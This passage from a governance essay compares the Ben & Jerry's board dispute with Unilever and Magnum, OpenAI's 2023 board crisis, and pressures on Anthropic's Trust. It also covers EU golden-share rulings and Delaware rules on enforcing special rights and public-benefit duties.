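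The directors sued in November 2024. Fortune (2024) reported their complaint that Unilever had not stayed neutral elsewhere, most notably over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Unilever had commercial reasons to want silence on Gaza, since it had lost sales in Indonesia and other Muslim-majority countries to consumers angry about Western governments' support for Israel. A ceasefire statement might have won back some of those customers, but it could also have restarted the dispute with the pension funds.

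Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, had worked there for more than thirty years and cooperated with the board. In February 2024, according to the brief, ter Kulve told him to fix the board and added, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." In March 2025 Unilever told the directors it planned to replace Stever within days and gave them four days to respond. The directors allege that Unilever had considered the change for months.

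Unilever had the right to make the final decision on Stever, and the directors could complain only that it had not consulted them in good faith. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

### Nine years, applied backwards

Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company on 6 December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake. Within ten days Magnum introduced new rules on who could be a director of Ben & Jerry's. One limited directors to nine years of service, including years already served. It disqualified Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, and two colleagues, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson.

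The remaining independent directors had to accept a new code of conduct that they said would have let Magnum control their personal phones and social media. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026, and both of those remaining had links to Magnum or Unilever.

Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time of the merger, once said of the independent board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The merger agreement sets no maximum term and bars the owner from removing independent directors unless most of them ask. Magnum says that it amended the bylaws properly and that the directors became ineligible rather than being removed. It has a better argument on the code of conduct, because the 2000 agreement required every director to accept Unilever's code. That dispute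 is over how much more a new owner could demand.

Rolls-Royce's articles guard against redefinitions of this kind, but Section 6.14 does not. It also allows only independent directors "then in office" to nominate their successors, and doesn't say who chooses new ones if none are left. For the weeks before the merger took effect, the drafters required the rest of the board to choose three outsiders if this happened, but they wrote no similar clause for the decades afterwards.

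Magnum also argued that Mittal was unfit to serve. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported Magnum's allegation that she had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal disputes the companies' allegations and sued for defamation in March 2026. Her complaint describes a campaign to intimidate her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). The plaintiffs' brief says Unilever offered her a prominent post at a nonprofit that Unilever would fund, on the condition that she resign and the directors drop their lawsuit.

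No court has decided which account is right. The merger agreement let only the other directors remove a chair, even an abusive one. That was a defect if Magnum's account is right, but the rule worked as intended if Mittal's is. An owner would look for a way around the rule whether it sincerely believed a director was unfit or wanted to silence her, and a court asked to enforce the rule might have to decide whether the director's conduct matters at all.

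### The position in 2026

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth, including the claims over blocked statements. According to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026), he held that the agreement sets out the board's powers "exhaustively" and that they do not include the right to sue on the company's behalf. The gap in the list of enforcers had mattered little while the two sides got on, but it had left nobody able to defend the board's most important power in court.

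Castel let the former directors pursue their challenge to the new eligibility rules and their claims over missed payments under the 2022 settlement. He ruled only that these claims had a legal basis, not that they were correct, as Magnum pointed out in a statement to Just Food.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation entirely. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reported that the directors had backgrounds in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added them improperly and was undermining the mission's independence. A spokesperson, Alex Gerrity, replied that the appointments gave the company the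 governance the merger agreement required.

The new directors may be as outspoken as the old ones, but they know how their predecessors left. The foundation had even less protection, because after the first ten years the agreement let Unilever stop the contributions if it no longer found the foundation's activities "reasonably acceptable".

### The five questions applied to both

| | OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's independent directors |
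|---|---|---|
| What did the right cover? | Everything a board can decide, including who ran the company | The social mission and brand, with disputed limits |
| Who held it? | Six directors, two of them executives on the other side of the dispute | Up to seven directors with no duty to run the business |
| What did the holder get to know? | What Altman and a few senior colleagues told it | What managers passed on, which Unilever allegedly restricted |
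| Who could override it? | Nobody in law, but staff and Microsoft in practice | The owner, by controlling the chief executive and then changing the rules on eligibility |
| Who could enforce it? | The directors themselves, by voting | Directors over appointments and removals, but nobody independent over the mission |

OpenAI's directors didn't need a court to enforce their decision, because the dismissal took effect as soon as they voted for it. The Ben & Jerry's directors could vote for a ceasefire statement, but someone who answered to Unilever had to publish it, and if Unilever refused, the directors could only sue. OpenAI's directors had the stronger right, but a decision that takes effect immediately also provokes an immediate response, and they had four days to win over employees they had not consulted. The Ben & Jerry's board lost more slowly, and had years to negotiate a settlement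 and publicise its case.

It also mattered whether the directors stayed united. With Altman and Brockman off OpenAI's board, four directors remained, so when Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and losing him made it much harder for the others to claim any support inside the company. The Ben & Jerry's directors stayed united, and Unilever and Magnum could not count on any of them to defect, which may be why the eventual solution was to disqualify them.

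Anthropic's trustees, like OpenAI's directors, can use their main power by voting and don't need an owner's cooperation. The tactic that emptied the Ben & Jerry's board could conceivably still be used in Delaware, where bylaws can set qualifications for directors. But a bylaw cannot contradict the charter, so the Trust's protection would depend on how precisely the charter describes whom the Trust may elect.

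### Other explanations

OpenAI's board gave no convincing reason for dismissing Altman, surprised its managers and had no replacement whom the staff would accept. Any of these mistakes might have been enough to lose the staff's support, so it is unclear whether employees would have supported the same directors if they had dismissed Altman over a documented danger, with Murati's public backing. The share sale and Microsoft's offer also came within days of each other, so it is impossible to tell whether 97% of employees would have signed the letter without one of them.

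The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of a board in 2025 without a staff revolt. It owned 28% of the company, had an experienced chair ready and wanted the company to make more money, which gave employees and investors little reason to resist. OpenAI's directors had none of these advantages. The comparison suggests that preparation and commercial motives matter as well as ownership, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show which matters most.

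The Ben & Jerry's dispute concerned political statements, on which employees and customers disagree, and a brand that made up a small part of Unilever's business. A veto over a dangerous AI model might attract broader support, or it might meet far stronger resistance because each month of delay would cost much more. New York law governed the contract, which concerned a Vermont company, so Castel's reading of it does not bind a Delaware court interpreting a charter.

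As with golden shares, famous disputes also leave out the boards that got their way, or gave in, without any publicity.

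## How investors, suppliers and staff put pressure on a veto holder

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff and Microsoft forced them to take him back. Pressure can also work before a dispute begins, because a veto holder who expects to lose may never start one.

### Formal and real authority

A holder may also stay quiet because it knows too little to object. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide under a contract or charter, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information.

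In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior has the right to choose one. Each must spend effort to learn which projects are good. If the superior learns enough, it picks the project it prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior accepts the proposal, because a blind choice could be disastrous and the two want the same thing often enough. The superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, so the superior makes the real decision with probability E and the subordinate with probability (1 − E)e. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, the subordinate decides 72% of the time, although the superior could lawfully overrule every one of those decisions.

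An uninformed veto holder, like the superior in this example, approves by default because refusing everything would stop the company, not because it is timid or lazy.

According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate's real authority depends partly on how overloaded the superiors are, how urgent the decision is and what reputation the subordinate has. All three could matter at Anthropic. At least two of its four trustees run other organisations, competitors may be about to release a similar model, and the managers are known for taking safety seriously, which makes it easier for the trustees to accept their word.

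Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Trust a veto that depends on information from the company. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. But the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks other AI systems already pose. The trustees can refuse, but they would be judging the company's own report on a model that its own staff had tested. Managers might also avoid the vote by relying on a different argument.

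### When it pays to hold back

A holder who does see the danger still has to decide whether to act. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let B be the benefit the holder expects from using its right once, q the chance that using it will cost the holder the right, and F the value of keeping the right for later. The holder acts if:

B > qF

Suppose the holder gains B = 10 by using the veto but loses F = 40 if it is then stripped of the right. If the chance of losing the right, q, is 0.3, the expected loss is 12, which exceeds the gain, so the holder refrains. If q is 0.1, the expected loss is only 4, so the holder acts. The tipping point is B/F, or 25%. An opponent can therefore deter a veto without abolishing the right, by persuading the holder that the chance of losing it is above 25%.

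| Circumstance | Effect on q | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the decision can override the holder | Raises it | Anthropic's founders and employees, if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly |
| Staff have another employer ready | Raises it | Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff |
| The holder gives no convincing reason | Raises it | The single vague sentence from OpenAI's board in 2023 |
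| Nobody can abolish the right without the holder's consent | Lowers it | A Delaware share that forms its own class |
| The holder asks for something managers can accept | Lowers it | The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested |
| The decision should also raise profits | Lowers it | The Novo Nordisk Foundation's new board |

F is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the holder will ever use the right. If trustees expect to back down in every future dispute, they should set F at zero and act now. Trustees who expect a far more dangerous model in two years have a good reason to wait, but the same reason may persuade them to wait again two years later. F also shrinks as the right nears its expiry date. In 1989, the British government had little to lose by using its golden share in Jaguar, which had fourteen months left to run.

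Using the veto can also damage the company, and therefore the purpose the holder is meant to protect. If that damage is C, the holder acts only if B − C > qF. With C = 7, the holder in the example does not act even at q = 0.1, because the net benefit of 3 is less than the expected loss of 4.

Lenders and suppliers mostly affect C, and people who can abolish the right affect q. Managers who control what the holder learns can change its estimate of B. This may be the easiest way to influence the holder, because the holder feels no pressure.

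### The conditions on OpenAI's funding

Investors in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary could not vote against the nonprofit's directors, but they could withhold their money. OpenAI had capped their returns since 2019 and warned them that it might never make a profit. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned down its recent funding rounds because of this structure. It wrote that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

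OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors who could ask for their money back if it had not restructured within two years. In spring 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would own shares in a public benefit corporation but no longer control it. On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to intervene. On 5 May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

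The nonprofit's board had thus been prepared to give up its control of the company. It changed its mind in large part because of the attorneys general, whose assent OpenAI needed. In terms of the model, the investors had raised C for the nonprofit, because refusing to restructure might have left it in control of a company that could not afford enough chips. They could not put the same pressure on the attorneys general, who did not need their money.

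The investors still got much of what they wanted. The restructuring of October 2025 gave them ordinary shares in place of capped returns, while the nonprofit kept the right to appoint directors. OpenAI had complained in its letter that the old structure lacked "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", but a company can provide those without changing who appoints its board. OpenAI wanted the attorney general's assent when it wrote the letter, so it had reason to exaggerate its need for a new structure. SoftBank's terms are better evidence of that need, because they put $20 billion at risk if OpenAI missed a fixed deadline.

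### Suppliers that own shares

Several of Anthropic's computing suppliers also own part of the company and lend it money. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found in the October prospectus that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, though it can drop capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimums from an amended filing. Broadcom leases chip equipment to Anthropic under a different arrangement.

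| Supplier | What Anthropic owes | Stake after the flotation | Further financing on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 13.4% | Up to $10 billion, partly dependent on revenue targets |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 14.6% | Up to $15 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Undisclosed | None reported |
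| Broadcom | Quarterly rent | About $1 billion of stock bought in November | Up to $42 billion, for the rent only |

The stakes are all in non-voting stock. Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and four chip companies bought another $26.0 billion of it alongside the flotation, according to Anthropic (2026). The contracts limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but either investor can waive its own limit.

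A supplier with a guaranteed minimum payment has less reason to object to a delay than one that charges by use, because it gets paid even while the chips sit idle. It would still lose money on its Anthropic shares if the delay lowered the company's value. Most of the pressure on the board would come from having to keep paying the bills during the delay.

Sharma, who sits on an international AI standards committee, recommends that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, or about $17 billion in an average 90 days. Anthropic could afford this, because it had $131 billion on hand before the flotation, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to keep about $117 billion of what it raised in November. Its existing models would also keep earning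 money during the delay.

A policy of repeated or lengthy delays would be much harder for Anthropic to pay for than a single pause. Its commitments come to roughly $900 billion, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. At that rate, the commitments would absorb all its revenue for more than 27 years, so the company can meet them only if it keeps growing very quickly. The trustees had little say over these commitments because their directors were not a majority of the board until April 2026.

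In theory, conditional financing makes the problem worse. If a delay reduced Anthropic's revenue below a target, Google could defer some of its funding just when the company needed it. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has exceeded these targets in the past. The flotation also weakened Google's leverage, because Google bought about $10 billion of stock. Anthropic now has that money without conditions, and the financing still on offer fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

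Broadcom's loans could even make it easier for Anthropic to delay a model, because they cover a bill that Anthropic would still owe during the delay. But the loans are expensive. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", with interest added to the debt each quarter. After a year, Anthropic would owe about $10.9 billion on a $10 billion note at 9%, or about $11.4 billion at 13%.

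SpaceXAI has simpler leverage because it can end its contract with Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI's chips, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of them are running. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If SpaceXAI disliked one of Anthropic's decisions, it could therefore withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power within months. Anthropic could also cancel to cut its costs during a long delay.

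Zinner points out that there is no public evidence that any supplier has used its contract to influence Anthropic's decisions. No reported contract term lets a supplier remove a trustee or abolish the Trust.

### Staff paid in shares

Fortune (2026) reported in June that a flotation at $1 trillion could make hundreds of Anthropic employees millionaires. An employee with 20,000 shares held stock worth $1.66 million at the offer price of $83. If the Trust's directors halted a release and the price fell by 10%, that employee would lose $166,000.

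People disagree about how much such losses influence staff. The petitioners who wrote to California's attorney general argued that OpenAI's employees had backed Altman in 2023 to protect their financial stakes. OpenAI called this an "outrageous claim" with "zero support". The employees' motives are unknown, but their position was unusual because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company surviving the week. A stock-market listing removes this dependence on a single planned sale. Once employees are free to sell, they can do so before or after a dispute, and those who have already sold have less reason to resist a delay.

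Staff can also push for caution. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026) in September, Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for AI companies to coordinate on slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, managers who overruled a well-founded veto would risk losing those employees.

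Class E shares give employees a small reason to stay and argue. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor, whereas a founder who joins one may be able to keep a say over the Class F votes. If employees have a vote on the Trust's future, those who quit in protest to join a rival would leave the decision to colleagues who were less upset.

### Anthropic's training delay

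On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

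The delay shows that a listed AI company can slow down without an order from a regulator. Management chose the delay, so it provides little evidence about the Trust and does not test whether anyone could impose a delay on the chief executive. In the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes "We recently decided" and mentions neither the trustees nor the board.

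It is also a weaker test of shareholder pressure than the dates suggest. Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This was apparently the same delay. If so, the company made the decision before it had any public shareholders, and investors who disliked it could have declined to buy shares.

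The share price cannot show what investors thought of the essay. Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell 6% in early trading on 20 November, but that was ten days before the essay. A German financial site's *Aufgrund von Sicherheitsbedenken verschiebt Anthropic den Start des Vortrainings* (2026), published the day after the essay, said that enthusiasm had returned to the stock market. There is no record of a sell-off in response to the essay. Shareholders who objected could have done little about it, because the founders' Class F share outvotes them.

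It is uncertain how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the delay's effect with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, which Lifland thought was slightly too low. If that estimate is right, the 42-day delay in training postponed dangerous capabilities by about 5% to 7% of its length. The effect was small mainly because Anthropic continued its other research.

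Amodei also promised that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland expects this to achieve more if the company keeps it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, delaying full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland may find small delays disappointing because he wants a complete pause in AI research. Still, the estimates suggest that Anthropic has not yet accepted a delay expensive enough to provoke serious opposition. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if "the question of public benefit becomes costly".

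In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its frontier development on its own. The November delay is evidence against that conclusion, though only weak evidence if Lifland's estimate is right. When Anthropic announced an earlier slowdown, before the flotation, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism holds up better, because managers who can choose a delay can also end it, and they are the people most exposed to pressure from investors, customers and staff.

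### Whether pressure corrects mistakes

Pressure can also correct trustees and directors when they are wrong. A holder without shares loses no money by refusing a harmless model, and may reconsider only when people who do lose money object. On this view, backing down at q = 0.3 usefully shows a holder that it did not care enough about the decision.

The strength of opposition to a veto depends on how much money the veto would cost, not on whether it is mistaken. A company might face twenty possible vetoes that would each cost it $5 billion, ten of them sound and ten mistaken. If pressure deters 60% of both kinds, four sound and four mistaken vetoes remain. The holder vetoes less often, but half of its vetoes are still mistaken. Pressure improves the holder's decisions only if the people applying it can tell sound vetoes from mistaken ones. Lenders who watch revenue targets lack the knowledge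 to do this. If well-informed engineers resisted mistaken vetoes much more strongly, they might deter eight of the ten mistaken vetoes and only three of the ten sound ones.

Research on owners who control companies with small stakes gives the objection some support. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, studied 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies. Companies were worth more when the largest owner had a bigger claim on the profits, and less when that owner's voting power exceeded that claim. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, studied American companies whose insiders had more votes than their stakes would normally carry. Where this gap was wider, chief executives earned more and managers more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value.

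The usual explanation is that controllers whose votes exceed their stake enjoy the benefits of a decision while others bear much of the cost. An owner with 2% of the stock, for example, bears only 2% of the cost of an extravagant headquarters, compared with half for an owner with 50%. Anthropic's founders, whose votes far exceed their stake, fit this pattern better than its trustees do. Jay Ritter's figures for technology IPOs point the other way, but they cover only three years, which may be too short for the costs of entrenched control to appear.

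The trustees have fewer ways to enrich themselves because they hold no equity, run no part of the business and cannot make acquisitions for their own benefit. They are more likely to be too cautious, inattentive or deferential to managers, and studies of how controllers benefit themselves do not measure those faults. These studies also leave out harm to people outside the company, so they would count a veto that cost shareholders $5 billion and prevented a disaster only as a loss.

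## Which special rights courts uphold and who can enforce them

A veto holder that withstands investors and staff can still fail if a court finds the veto unlawful, or if nobody with standing (the legal right to bring a case) is willing to enforce it. European governments have mostly lost cases over whether their golden shares are lawful. Between 2000 and 2013, the EU's Court of Justice delivered 18 rulings on golden shares, and only two of the arrangements survived, according to ECGI.

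### Golden shares and the free movement of capital

The EU's treaties prohibit restrictions on moving capital between member states, and moving capital includes buying enough of a company to take an effective part in running it. A golden share makes a large stake less attractive to foreign investors, even though it may let them buy the stock, because a minister can override the influence they pay for. In three judgments on 4 June 2002, the European Court of Justice held that rules which dissuade investors in this way restrict the movement of capital.

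Such a restriction can still be lawful. It must serve an important public interest, apply equally to the state's own citizens and other Europeans, and go no further than necessary. Most governments failed at least one part of this test:

| Case | The state's special right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 2002 | A limit on shares held by other Europeans, and ministerial approval for stakes above 10% | Struck down: it discriminated, and protecting the state's finances is no justification |
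| Elf-Aquitaine, France, 2002 | Ministerial approval for large stakes, and a power to oppose certain transfers | Struck down: protecting oil supplies was legitimate, but investors could not tell when the minister would refuse |
| Belgium, 2002 | A power to oppose certain decisions about gas and pipeline networks | Upheld |
| BAA, Britain, 2003 | Consent to sell an airport or wind up the company, and a 15% cap on voting shares | Struck down: Britain offered no public-interest justification |
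| Volkswagen, Germany, 2007 | A 20% cap on votes, a 20% blocking minority and reserved board seats | Struck down: Germany did not show why workers or small shareholders needed these rights |

Britain argued that its special share in BAA, the airport operator, was part of the company's articles and therefore a matter of private law. The European Court of Justice's *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003) records that Britain expressly declined to argue that the share served a public interest. Britain therefore had no other defence when the private-law argument failed. Spain lost the same day over its approval rules for five privatised companies, even though those rules were due to expire after ten years.

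The Volkswagen case concerned the combined effect of several rules. German company law normally requires a 75% majority for major resolutions, so a shareholder needs more than 25% to block one. A special law raised the majority to 80%, which let the state of Lower Saxony block resolutions with its 20% stake. It also capped any other shareholder's votes at 20%, however much it owned. The European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007) explains that these rules gave public shareholders more influence than their investment would normally give them.

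After losing the original case, Germany repealed the voting cap and the reserved seats but kept the 20% blocking minority, which left Lower Saxony with a veto. The Commission sued again and lost. Agence Europe's *Commission loses Volkswagen Law case* (2013) reported the Court's finding that Germany had complied with the earlier judgment.

### What Belgium did differently

Belgium held golden shares in SNTC, which owned pipelines, and Distrigaz, a gas company. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) describes how they worked:

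1. The company had to notify the energy minister before it sold strategic assets, pledged them as security or changed their use. The minister had 21 days to object.
2. Two government representatives attended board meetings without a vote. If they thought a decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it, and their request suspended the decision.
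3. The minister then had eight working days to annul the decision. Otherwise it became final.

The second procedure could delay a board decision by at most twelve working days if the representatives had been properly invited to the meeting.

France and Belgium were both protecting energy supplies, but France lost and Belgium won because their powers worked differently. The Belgian companies could go ahead unless the minister intervened in time, the powers covered only decisions about strategic assets, and the minister had to give reasons that a court could review. The Commission suggested long-term supply contracts or a licensing system as milder alternatives, but the Court said neither would necessarily allow a quick response in a crisis.

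The Court is therefore likely to uphold a golden share that protects a real public interest, states precisely when the government can use it, sets tight deadlines and allows a court to review each use. The deadlines are the most flexible of these conditions, since the Court has said that even prior approval can be lawful if the criteria are objective and known in advance. The U.S. Steel golden share would struggle to meet the first condition, because a veto over the company's name protects no vital supply.

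These rulings restrict governments. In the Volkswagen case, the Court held Germany responsible because only its legislature could change the rules. When the owners of a company such as Ecosia give a veto share to a private foundation, no government is using its power, so the same test would not normally apply.

### Security concerns and the return of state vetoes

Governments gave up golden shares more readily when they had another way to protect the same interest. ECGI cites research by Benjamin Werner showing that France could still screen foreign investors after abolishing its golden share in Elf, and that Britain had regulators for water and electricity. Germany and Italy had no comparable substitutes and resisted for longer.

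The EU has now made the French substitute compulsory. Rules published on 26 June 2026 require every member state to screen foreign investment in sensitive areas, including critical technologies, according to EUbusiness's *EU strengthens screening of foreign investment* (2026). The rules also cover EU-based investors whose ultimate owners are outside the EU. Governments have 18 months to comply.

The legal scholar Tim Oswald prefers investment screening to golden shares. In Verfassungsblog's *The Return of Golden Shares and Global Politics* (2025), he argues that a golden share discourages harmless investors along with dangerous ones, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Screening can single out a particular buyer, but it mainly examines the purchase, and governments increasingly want a say over what the buyer does afterwards. When an American investor bought half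 of Opella, the maker of the painkiller Doliprane, in April 2025, France's state investment bank took 1.8% of the company and a board seat. Freshfields' *The rise of golden shares* reports that the arrangement also keeps production of certain medicines in France.

Italy's "golden power" law lets the government block takeovers or attach conditions to them without owning any shares. In April 2025 it imposed conditions that derailed UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM, although both banks were Italian. The European Commission opened proceedings in November. *European Commission challenges Italy over golden power on mergers* (Euronews, 2025) reported the Commission's concern that a law meant to protect national security allowed unjustified interventions. Italy amended the law two months later, as *Reforming the Italian FDI regime* (D'Amario, Valoti and Lobaccaro) explains.

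A government cannot avoid review simply by citing security. In March 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the Court, considered Estonia's rules for removing non-EU equipment from mobile networks. Jones Day's *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures* summarises her opinion that such rules must still be proportionate. The older test therefore still matters, though judges may accept security reasons more readily than they did in 2002.

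### Contracts and charters in Delaware

Delaware has no similar presumption against special rights, but its courts have argued about which document must contain them. In the 2024 Moelis case, Vice Chancellor Laster struck down vetoes that a founder held by contract, because only the statute or the charter can limit the board's authority to manage the company.

Ken Moelis also had 96.8% of the shareholder votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). The contract was still useful to him because shareholders do not vote on most board decisions.

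Delaware's legislature reversed the rule within months. *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added § 122(18), which lets a company promise current or future stockholders that it will not take specified actions, or that it will first get the consent of named "persons or bodies". The board decides what the company must receive in return. The law took effect on 1 August 2024 and covers older contracts, but not lawsuits pending on that date, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old rules.

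The appeal depended on whether the contract was "void" or "voidable". A void act is one a company can never lawfully do, and it stays invalid however long a challenger waits. A voidable act is defective but could have been done properly, so a court can reject a late challenge. Laster had treated the contract as void. According to Reed Smith's *Moelis reversed*, Delaware's Supreme Court called it voidable in January 2026 because the company could have achieved the same result by amending its charter. The pension fund challenging the contract had bought its shares in November 2014 but did not sue until March 2023.

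Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court did not decide whether the terms were valid or rule on the substance of § 122(18), so founders cannot take the reversal as approval of such contracts.

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical medicines company, wants to give its charity a veto over mergers. Because the charity already holds a share, § 122(18) allows Larch to grant the veto by contract.

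| | Veto in the charter | Veto in a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Usually the board and the shareholders | The board and the charity |
| If the two documents conflict | The charter prevails | Larch does not have to honour the conflicting term |
| If shareholders want to remove it | The charity can defeat the amendment in a separate class vote | They could try to add a conflicting clause to the charter |
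| If Larch ignores it | A court can treat the merger as invalid | The charity has the remedies of contract law |

The second and third rows are the main reason a charter right is safer. Larch could promise in the contract never to add a conflicting clause, but the charity would have to sue to enforce that promise, whereas a class vote would let it block the clause by voting no. The last row also matters to a holder without a financial stake. If Larch broke the contract, the charity would have lost no money, so damages would be worth little to it and it would need a judge willing to stop the merger.

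Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation both elect directors under their companies' charters. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets its approval right from a contract between the company and the Foundation. § 122(18) probably supports this arrangement, because the Foundation is a stockholder and a committee is a "body". But the Foundation's veto over charter changes protects it as the holder of Class N stock, and may not extend to a separate contract about safety.

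### Who can enforce a public benefit

Under § 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders can sue over a PBC's balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of its shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

Going public greatly reduces the stake shareholders need to bring a case against a company of Anthropic's size. Judging by its Public Benefit Fund's holding, Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, 2% of them would be worth about $28 billion, while the $2 million threshold requires only 24,097 shares. Two employees with 20,000 shares each could now bring a case together. OpenAI is still private, so at its $852 billion valuation the plaintiffs would need about $17 billion of stock.

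Anthropic's Trust cannot meet the threshold because it holds a single share with no economic rights. Its trustees can replace directors who neglect the public benefit, but they cannot sue them by this route.

A successful shareholder may get little from the directors personally, so the realistic goal is a court order that changes what the company does. Delaware lets a charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under § 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter says otherwise. Owning company stock does not by itself create a conflict. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must also meet Delaware's usual rules for such cases, so a campaigner generally cannot buy shares after a bad decision and then challenge it.

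Members of the public cannot sue on this basis, because PBC directors owe them no duty under the statute. People injured by a product may have ordinary legal claims, but usually only after the injury. A reasonable argument for excluding the public is that Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, so a claim open to every beneficiary would be open to everyone alive. But this leaves enforcement to investors, who often have the least reason to want a delay.

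### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI has a public enforcer because a charity controls it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has only two parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The company that builds the models is not a party to the agreement. If it broke one of the conditions, the simplest case would therefore be against the Foundation, for failing to use its power over the company. The attorney general "reserves all rights and waives none", so he could also use his general authority over charities. His assent depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and false information might let him reopen the restructuring. Reopening it would now be difficult in practice, because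 investors have held their new shares for more than a year.

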